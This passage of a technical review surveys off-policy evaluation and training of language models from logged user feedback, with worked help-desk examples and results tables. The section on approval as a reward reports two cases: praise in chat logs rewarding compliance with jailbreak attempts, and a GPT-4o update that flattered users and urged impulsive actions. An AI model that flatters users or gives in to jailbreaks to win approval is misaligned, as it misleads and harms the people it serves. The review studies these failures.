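The method assumes that the features account for the action's whole effect on the outcome. Suppose half of the logged guides have pictures and solve 80% of problems, while the other half are plain and solve 60%. If the new model writes only plain guides, its true success rate is 60%, and the estimate of 70% is too high. Saito and Joachims derive a formula for this bias. Here it multiplies the share of guides in the log, the shares of the two kinds among the guides, the difference in their success rates, and the difference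 in their individual importance weights:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) × (10 − 0) = 0.10

Putting the two kinds of guide in separate groups removes the bias but raises the weight of a plain guide from 5 to 10. With 1,000 rows, the standard error rises from 0.055 to 0.075, but the estimate is still typically closer to the truth because the bias is gone. With fewer than about 260 rows, the coarse grouping would typically be closer despite its bias. Saito and Joachims therefore recommend leaving out some features on purpose. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) objects that this remains a dilemma, since detailed features bring back the variance and coarse ones can add a lot of bias.

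Some kind of grouping is clearly needed. In Saito and Joachims' experiments, the mean squared error of ordinary importance weighting grew more than 300-fold when the number of actions rose from 10 to 5,000 and the log stayed the same size. But those experiments used a fixed list of actions, and a language model has no such list. If the new model's guides all name a menu that doesn't exist, no grouping of the old guides will reveal the error.

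### Choosing a prompt instead of a sentence

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by leaving the language model unchanged and only choosing its prompt. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) train a small policy that picks one prompt from a list for each user. The language model then writes a sentence, and the log records whether the user liked it. This takes less compute than fine-tuning, and it also works with models available only through a company's interface.

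With a thousand prompts, importance weights can still be very large, but different prompts often lead to similar sentences. The method therefore compares how likely the new and old prompt policies are to produce a sentence *near* the logged one:

w = P(a sentence near s | x, new policy) / P(a sentence near s | x, old policy)

An embedding represents each sentence as a list of numbers and determines which sentences are near one another. Overlap is now easier to satisfy, because the old policy only needs to have produced similar sentences, perhaps in response to other prompts. This assumes that similar sentences get similar rewards. A wider neighbourhood gives smaller weights but more bias, because it mixes sentences that users would react to differently.

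In simulations with 1,000 actions, the method did better with 500 logged rows than its competitors did with 8,000. Kiyohara and colleagues also tested it on film descriptions written by the model Mistral-7B, using 1,000 prompts and 50,000 logged rows. A program trained on the MovieLens film ratings simulated the users, so real users might respond differently. On average, its policies improved on descriptions written without a prompt by about five times as much as the other methods' policies did.

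### Sampling the old system until it writes the right type of answer

Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, propose PolicyLift, which doesn't need a list of prompts. It has three stages:

1. *Learn a few types of answer.* A network sorts the logged answers into a small number of types. Training rewards types that help predict the outcome, that occur in similar contexts, and that are all reasonably common.
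2. *Choose a type for each context.* A second model predicts the outcome of each type. The policy picks the type with the best prediction, ignoring types that the old system would produce too rarely in that context.
3. *Generate an answer of that type.* The old system writes drafts until one has the chosen type, and the user receives that draft.

At the help desk, the types might be short fixes and guides. The policy would choose guides, and since the old system writes a guide 20% of the time, it would take five drafts on average to get one. Limiting the number of drafts to ten would reduce computation, but about 11% of customers would get an arbitrary draft, and the desk would solve 68% of problems rather than 70%.

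#### The deployment gap

It may seem wasteful to keep drawing from the old system when a better model could write a guide at the first attempt. Schweisthal and colleagues justify this with a theorem:

value in use = value estimated for the types + deployment gap

This equation uses each type's true average outcome, so it leaves out errors from the second stage. For each type, the gap is the average outcome of the texts users receive minus the average outcome of the old system's texts of that type. The total gap is the average of these gaps over the types the policy chooses.

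If another model wrote guides that solved only 40% of problems, the gap would be 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, and the desk would do worse than before despite choosing the better type. The gap is zero when the old system writes the guides, because the log contains the results of those guides. PolicyLift therefore doesn't need Saito and Joachims' assumption that all texts of one type work equally well. It still needs a log without hidden confounding, and a bad prediction in the second stage can make it choose the wrong type.

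A second theorem gives a lower bound on the possible improvement if the types help predict outcomes. With the help-desk numbers, the bound is only 0.003, while choosing guides would gain 0.16. The theorem shows why the types should be predictive, but its bound is too loose to forecast a gain.

#### Experiments

Schweisthal and colleagues tested PolicyLift on artificial numerical data, on headlines written by GPT-5.4 mini for real articles, and on Kiyohara and colleagues' film descriptions. They also replaced the learned types with simpler ones. The table shows the improvement over the old system:

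| Types of answer | Artificial data | Headlines | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.158 | 0.048 | 0.133 |
| Trained only to predict outcomes | 0.155 | 0.006 | 0.150 |
| Clusters of similar answers | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.090 |
| Random | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.012 |

On the film descriptions, the full PolicyLift method raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. A method that knew which prompt had produced each description reached 0.227, and a version of Kiyohara and colleagues' method reached 0.268. The uncertainty ranges of all three overlap, so PolicyLift did about as well with less information. The overlap also casts some doubt on the fivefold advantage that Kiyohara and colleagues reported on their own benchmark.

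Random types did nearly as well as learned types, so the main results are weaker evidence for learning the types. All the rewards came from formulas or trained programs rather than live readers. PolicyLift also doesn't try to pick the best answer within each type. It can help a company use its old model better, but not decide whether to replace it.

### Correcting an automatic judge

To judge a replacement, a developer can have the new model answer some prompts and ask other language models to score the answers. This is a form of the direct method, so it fails if the judges are biased. OTROPE, the method that Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, introduce, corrects the judges using human ratings of an older model's answers:

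V̂ = average judge score of the new answers + Σ wᵢ (human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

The sum runs over the old answers, and their weights add up to 1. The important question is how to set them. Suppose the judge is right about short fixes on average but gives guides 0.60 when people would give them 0.70. The new model writes only guides, so its average score from the judge is 0.60. *Prediction-powered inference*, an existing method, weights all old answers equally. Only 20% of those answers are guides, so it adds 0.02 and estimates 0.62. The right correction is 0.10, the judge's average error on guides.

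A doubly robust estimate with ordinary importance weights would be right on average, but when answers are long, nearly all of the weights in a typical log are close to zero. The correction is then also close to zero, and the estimate stays near the judge's 0.60.

OTROPE sets the weights by *optimal transport*, which finds the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the least total movement. It represents each answer as a point in an embedding space and chooses the weights that minimize the movement needed to turn the old answers into the new ones. Since the weights are free to vary, the best plan matches each new answer to the nearest old one, so an old answer's weight is the share of new answers for which it is the nearest. The software smooths these matches to speed up the calculation. The method doesn't require the probability that either model gave to an answer.

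The method assumes that the old answers cover the region of the embedding space where the new answers lie, and that the judge's error changes gradually from one point to the next. The second assumption could fail if two guides differ only in the name of one button, because their embeddings would be close together even though only one of the guides works.

Convergence can also be slow. One part of the theoretical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of human ratings and d is roughly the number of directions in which the answers vary. If d is 10, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many ratings. Xiang and colleagues therefore compress the embeddings before matching.

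They tested OTROPE on two public collections of human preferences. The quantity to estimate was how often people preferred a model's answers to those of a pool of opponents. A majority vote of small language models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, served as the judge. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers |
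|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| Doubly robust | 13.0 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 12.4 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| OTROPE | 2.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| One large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 | 16.4 |

The first two columns come from Chatbot Arena and the last two from RewardBench 2. OTROPE was the most accurate method in every column, but its errors on RewardBench 2 had standard deviations of 8.3 and 5.9 points across repetitions. A developer who ran the evaluation once could easily get an estimate off by 15 points.

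OTROPE's accuracy also depends on the embedding. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the embeddings with simple word statistics, OTROPE's error for GPT-4 rose from 2.9 to 11.4 points, slightly higher than the doubly robust method's. OTROPE still won or tied in the other three comparisons with word statistics.

OTROPE handles single answers. For agents that take many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the log and lets the new model act inside it. This avoids importance weights, but the simulator has to predict the results of actions that may never appear in the log.

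### Reusing human rankings

Some logs contain rankings of several answers to the same prompt. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses these rankings to estimate how often a new model's first choice among a set of answers would match people's favourite.

The old model's log consists of ordered lists of answers, but people's preferences depend on which answers they see, not on the order in which the old model ranked them. Bhargava and colleagues therefore compute the importance weight by dividing the new model's probability of the set of answers by the old model's, instead of using the probabilities of the ordered list. A set has a higher probability than any single ordering of it because it covers every possible ordering, of which there are 5,040 for seven answers.

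If people have ranked every possible answer, the set is the same for both models and every weight equals 1. Suppose the help desk has only two replies, people prefer the guide in 80% of comparisons, and a new model would choose it 70% of the time. The new model would agree with people 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, whatever the old model preferred.

Bhargava and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven answers by well-known models. Microsoft's Phi-3 was the logging policy, and the policies under evaluation were mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. When people ranked more than two answers, weighting the sets gave the smallest errors, and ordinary importance weighting always gave the largest. With two answers, the direct method did well because people were almost evenly split on most pairs, so predicting 50% every time was nearly right.

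The test treated the seven logged answers as the only possible ones, so it measured whether a model can recognise the answer people like. A new model could rank seven mediocre answers perfectly and still write a worse one itself.

### Reward models that go out of date

In the usual two-stage procedure, developers fit a reward model to logged preferences and then train the language model to get high scores. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the standard approach, which uses the Bradley–Terry model:

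P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r(x, answer 1) − r(x, answer 2))

Here r is the score and σ is the same function as in DPO. In off-policy evaluation terms, the reward model is a direct-method model of outcomes.

The reward model learns from answers that the language model wrote before the second stage. As the language model changes, its answers look less like the ones people compared, and the scores become less reliable. The scores can keep rising while people find the answers no better, or worse. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data from the original model may not solve this. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training finds the best fit to the old answers, which may be a poor fit to the new ones.

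Their correction is to refit the reward model on the same human choices, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current model would be likely to write:

w = [π(answer 1 | x) × π(answer 2 | x)] / [π₁(answer 1 | x) × π₁(answer 2 | x)]

π is the current model and π₁ is the one that wrote the answers. The developer trains the language model, refits the reward model with these weights, and repeats. No new human choices are necessary, but the developer must know the probabilities that π₁ gave to the logged answers.

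Ackermann and colleagues tested the method mostly with a larger reward model standing in for people. On a summarising task, they measured how often it preferred a model's summary to a reference summary:

| Language model | Ordinary training (PPO) | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |

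The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about 3 to 4 percentage points.

These results don't show that importance weighting caused most of the improvement. The method also changes the KL penalty to keep the language model close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a separate run with Pythia, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method with two refits reached 71.7%.

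The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001 to control the variance. Each weight covers two whole answers, so a ratio of 1.02 per token gives a weight of about 2,800 for two 200-token answers. Raising it to that power reduces it to 1.008, and even a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes 0.79. A refit that counted every comparison equally would be the most useful test of how much the weights contribute.

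### Protection against one wrong model

Training on human preferences can depend on two models, either of which may be wrong. The *preference model* predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The *reference policy* supplies the propensities, which are the probabilities of the logged answers. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines the two so that, with enough data, the result is right if either model is correct.

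The method estimates how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the reference policy's. A preference model first predicts this rate by comparing new answers with logged ones. The method then uses the recorded choices to correct this prediction, multiplying each prediction error by an importance weight, much as the doubly robust estimator does for ordinary rewards.

As with ordinary rewards, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. The paper's error bounds for standard methods contain one of these errors by itself, the reward model's for PPO and the reference policy's for DPO.

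Xu and colleagues checked this with artificial preferences about film reviews, for which they knew the true preference rate, 68.1%. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy by using a model without the relevant fine-tuning. The error became much smaller as the log grew unless both were spoiled, in which case it hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons.

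They also trained language models with this estimate as the objective and used GPT-4o to compare the answers. On summaries, where the available reference policy was known to be inaccurate, their method beat seven variants of DPO, winning between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons. On general conversation, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO but roughly matched DPO, while a version with a more flexible preference model did best. On instructions unlike the training data, the flexible version did about as well as the variants of DPO designed for noisy preferences.

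The guarantee requires an upper limit on the importance weights, which is hard to meet for long answers. In practice, Xu and colleagues clip the weights, so a correct reference policy no longer fully protects against a bad preference model.

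## Training on logs of user conversations

A chat service's log has the same basic parts as the help desk's. The context is the conversation so far, the action is the model's answer, and the feedback is whatever the user does next. But few users say directly whether an answer worked, so developers often must infer this from messages users wrote for other reasons.

### What users leave behind

The logged answers are demonstrations only of the model that wrote them. The new information comes from the users:

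| What the user does | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A report of the outcome | The user rates how pleasant the answer was |
| Says thank you | A report of the outcome | The user is being polite |
| Says the answer is wrong | A report of the outcome | The user is mistaken |
| Corrects the answer | A report, plus part of a demonstration | The correction suits only this user |
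| Repeats or rephrases the request | An indirect report of failure | The user has changed their mind |
| Leaves | Nothing definite | The answer worked, or the user gave up |
| Buys a recommended product | An outcome | The user later returns it |

*UPSHIFT* (2026) uses follow-up messages to learn individual users' preferences. It assumes that people give feedback to get an answer they will like better, so the next answer should, on average, satisfy them more than the previous one. The paper allows for exceptions when the model misunderstands, the user's goals change, or the follow-up moves on to the next part of the task.

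*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings from so few users can mislead even if every rating is accurate. Suppose the help desk sends the short fix (A) and the step-by-step guide (B) to 10,000 customers each, chosen at random. A solves the problem for 5,000 customers and B for 7,000. Of the customers whose problem is solved, 3% rate A but only 1% rate B, because the guide has worn them out. Of the rest, 2% rate either reply. A then gets 150 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 60%, while B gets 70 and 60, a rate of 54%, although B solves more problems. Correcting for wrong ratings wouldn't help, because none of them are wrong. To find out which reply solves more problems, the desk would have to contact some of the customers who left no rating.

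Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues trained a translation system on logs from the shopping site eBay in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018). Shoppers' five-star ratings of translations were too unreliable to improve the system significantly, but signals from how people used translations in a search task did improve it. Logs like these also often lack useful propensities. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) explains that commercial services mostly avoid experimenting with translations that might be worse.

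Implicit feedback is much more common. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations. Some of the conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly test models, and the rest from WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Later in the conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Much of it was negative, and praise was rare.

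Finding this feedback automatically is harder. The annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### When approval becomes the reward

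The simplest way to use these signals is to encourage answers that users liked and discourage the others. But Liu and colleagues found that, in both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS came from attempts to "jailbreak" a model, or get it to ignore its safety rules. Users praised the model for complying, so a learner that maximised praise would learn to comply with such attempts.

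Training on approval from ordinary users can also cause problems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

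Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which generally looked good, and a small A/B test, in which users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

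The A/B test was a poor check on the training because the measures OpenAI uses in such tests include the same thumbs ratings. A help-desk trial has the same flaw if it records customers' ratings instead of whether their problems were fixed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is probably a better proxy, but flattery may also keep some people satisfied for a long time.

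### Does it help to know what users said?

A comment such as "Could you label the y-axis?" tells a developer more than a thumbs-down does. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from this extra information:

1. They used GPT-4o-mini to find answers that had drawn negative feedback.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to each request. In one version it saw the old answer and the user's feedback, and in the other it saw only the request.
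3. They fine-tuned two older models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time.

They then tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers.

| Model and log | MT-Bench, feedback hidden | MT-Bench, feedback used | WildBench, feedback hidden | WildBench, feedback used |
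|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback raised scores in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and made no difference in the other. On WildBench it lowered scores in every comparison, and Vicuna scored below the 26.0 it had achieved before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already contain clear instructions, so a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may follow those instructions less closely. The unreliable detector may also have lowered scores, since some of what it labeled negative feedback probably wasn't.

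Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative didn't solve the problem. Vicuna trained with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, barely improved on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench.

Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the new answers directly. It rated the answers written with feedback higher 48% of the time when its input included the user's feedback, and only 19% of the time when it didn't. The 19% is weak evidence against feedback, because without the feedback the model couldn't credit an answer for giving the user what they wanted. The 48% is stronger evidence, because the model had the feedback and still rated those answers higher less than half the time.

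#### The reply: blame the judge

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful but automatic judges do not detect its usefulness. They had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise faulty answers with and without feedback.

In one test, they planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and generated short comments explaining how to fix them. In the other, they used 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision had dealt with the feedback and, separately, compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

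| Test and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge prefers the answer written with feedback, all cases | The same, where only that answer fixed the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large | 86% | 96% | 27% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small | 49% | 81% | 51% | 81% |
| Real feedback, large | 70% | 89% | 33% | 34% |
| Real feedback, small | 26% | 53% | 35% | 54% |

In every row, feedback raised the share of issues fixed. A perfect judge would score 100% in the last column, because only one of the two answers had fixed the issue. On real conversations, the judge chose the answer that fixed the issue only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

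In a simpler comparison, between an original answer and a version with a planted error, the judge picked the original more than 96% of the time. Revising an answer also changes its style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions without feedback made more changes to style and fewer to substance. They think the judge favors the more polished style and misses the remaining error.

A model also seems to be worse at judging errors that it can't fix by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on questions where it had fixed the planted error without help, and 72% where it had needed feedback. Users may therefore be supplying information that the model lacks, which a judge with similar knowledge would tend to undervalue. Even a comment saying only that the answer was wrong raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 percentage points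 for the large model and 10 for the small one.

#### How strong the reply is

The results with planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. When people checked a sample of the automatic verdicts on whether an error was gone, their agreement with the verdicts had a kappa of 0.81. On real conversations the kappa was only 0.24, so the measure behind the rise from 70% to 89% often differed from human judgement.

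This also weakens the evidence that the judge can't recognise a fix. For the large model on real conversations, the judge preferred the answer written with feedback 33% of the time overall and 34% of the time when only that answer had supposedly fixed the issue. We would expect such similar figures if the judge couldn't recognise a fix, but also if the measure of a fix contained very little information. The small model's results are more informative, because the judge's preference rose from 35% to 54% in the same comparison.

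The measure also favours the reviser that received the user's feedback over the one that didn't, because the model that checks for a fix grades revisions against that same feedback. This is reasonable when the feedback describes a known error. But a real user may be wrong, and an answer that accepts a mistaken correction would still count as fixed.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but didn't train a model on them. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but the losses Liu and colleagues found on WildBench came from trained models answering new questions. A biased judge may explain some of those losses, but it doesn't easily explain why the same judge, GPT-4, mostly gave higher scores on MT-Bench to the models trained with feedback. So far, there is much better evidence that feedback can help repair the answer it refers to than that it can improve answers to other people.

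### Deciding what should change the model

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is a better answer for this user, but a model trained to give one in response to the original request would give vegan recipes to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use this example to explain why they kept only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question. Their automatic filter kept 48% of the real feedback. Liu and colleagues describe no such filter, which may be another reason the results differ.

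#### Separating corrections from preferences

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, build this distinction into training. Their system, SLIFT, has the model split each message into separate points and give each one a label:

- *Fix*: something every fully valid answer to the original request must have, such as a correct date.
- *Spec*: an optional refinement, such as an analogy from cooking.
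- *Null*: anything that gives no reliable guidance for the original request, such as a request for an unrelated poem.

In real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points in users' follow-ups Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. By these labels, only the points marked Fix should change the model's default behaviour.

SLIFT uses the Fix points to train one small set of added weights. A frozen copy of the model is given the corrections and predicts each token of the logged answer. The model in training learns to make similar predictions without the corrections. SLIFT trains a second set of weights on the Spec points to decide whether to keep a finished answer or suggest a refinement.

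Learning when to leave an answer unchanged was important. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the full system scored 69.7% with Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model. Removing the training examples in which the right decision was to keep the answer lowered the score to 57.6%, below the untrained model's 66%.

#### Separating lessons from noise

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, are more concerned with whether to believe the feedback. If a user's comment is very different from anything the model would have expected, it may contain something the model doesn't know, or it may be nonsense. They point out that a system trying to improve itself can't tell which. Their method, UNO, therefore treats surprising feedback more cautiously:

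1. The model turns each user's feedback into rules, such as "use less technical language", and rewrites its answer to follow them.
2. UNO groups conversations with similar requests and rules.
3. For each group, the model predicts the rules without seeing the feedback. The difference between the predicted and actual rules is the *cognitive gap*.
4. If the gap is small, UNO trains added weights to prefer the rewritten answers, and keeps them only if they pass a test against the original model.
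5. If the gap is large or the test fails, UNO instead trains a critic to predict what users would complain about. The original model then uses the critic's comments to revise its drafts.

A wrong lesson in the last step does less harm, because the model that writes the answers doesn't change. But the small-gap groups mostly contain advice the model could almost have produced on its own, so this part of the method may miss the most valuable feedback.

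The researchers tested UNO on MemoryBench, which trains a system on past conversations and then gives it new requests. These are the scores for phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters:

| Length of request and answer | No training | Fine-tuning on all rewritten answers | DPO on all pairs | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request, long answer | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| Short request, short answer | 72.2 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
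| Long request, long answer | 57.1 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 57.8 |
| Long request, short answer | 46.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 | 52.6 |

UNO improved on the untrained model in all four rows, while fine-tuning and DPO made it worse in three, even though they used the rewritten answers that UNO had prepared. Answering with UNO takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

#### Simulated users are too helpful

MemoryBench uses language models to simulate users. Li and colleagues checked whether feedback was relevant to the answer, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users.

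SLIFT's gains were also larger with simulated feedback than with real conversations. With simulated feedback, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score on MemoryBench from 49.2 to 55.9. When Ministral 3 learned from real conversations, its score rose by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality. On new requests from the same source as the training conversations, where we might expect the largest gain, its win rate against the logged answers rose by only about 1 point. UNO also beat the alternatives on real logs, but its detailed results come from simulated logs.

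Shops have the advantage of recording some real outcomes, such as purchases. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com. The system first learns to rank the product that the customer bought as high as possible. It then learns from customers' remarks, which can explain why a recommendation failed, much as SLIFT learns from corrections. The researchers report better recommendations than with other methods. However, the first stage leaves out conversations that did not end in a sale. The second stage includes some of those conversations but discards remarks that change the subject or abandon the task.

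#### Keeping the comment as text

Most of these systems turn comments into rules, labels or preferences before training. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects to reducing comments to a single number. For example, "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become a reward of 0.8, although the responses they describe need opposite changes.

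Their method trains the model to predict the answer from the request and the comment together. To get a good answer, the developer then supplies the comment they would like to receive. For a request x, an answer a and a comment c, the trained model approximates:

π(a | x, c) ∝ π₀(a | x) × P(c | x, a)

Here π₀ is the model that wrote the log, and P(c | x, a) is the probability that the answer would draw that comment. If the help desk's only comments were "solved" and "unsolved", asking for "solved" would send B to 26% of customers, as filtering does, so any advantage over filtering has to come from richer comments. A model trained on comments like "correct but too long" and "short but wrong" might be able to produce a short, correct answer, even if such answers are rare in the log. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat filtering and GRPO.

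### Mouse and eye movements

People who write no feedback still scroll and read. Chang and colleagues recorded this behaviour from 59 paid crowd workers, who asked language models about topics of their choice. A website tracked the workers' mouse positions and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. In 695 of the tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

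Reward models given only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A simple classifier that used mouse and eye movements was right 64% of the time, compared with 63% for mouse movements alone and 61% for eye movements alone. People tended to read further into answers they liked. Mouse movements were most informative for long answers, because people have to scroll to read them.

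The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the results out of 10. The text-based predictions improved the average score by 0.12, and the mouse-based ones by 0.35. Adding eye movements made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam data were noisy. Training on the workers' stated preferences improved the score by only 0.11, but the comparison isn't quite fair because only the predictions came with confidence levels, which let the researchers use robust DPO.

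Reading time is also a proxy, since a customer may spend a long time on a paragraph because it is useful or because it is confusing. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and knew that the website was recording them, so ordinary users may behave differently. The method can't score an answer until somebody has read it, so each new round of training would require recording more people as they read. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without consent.
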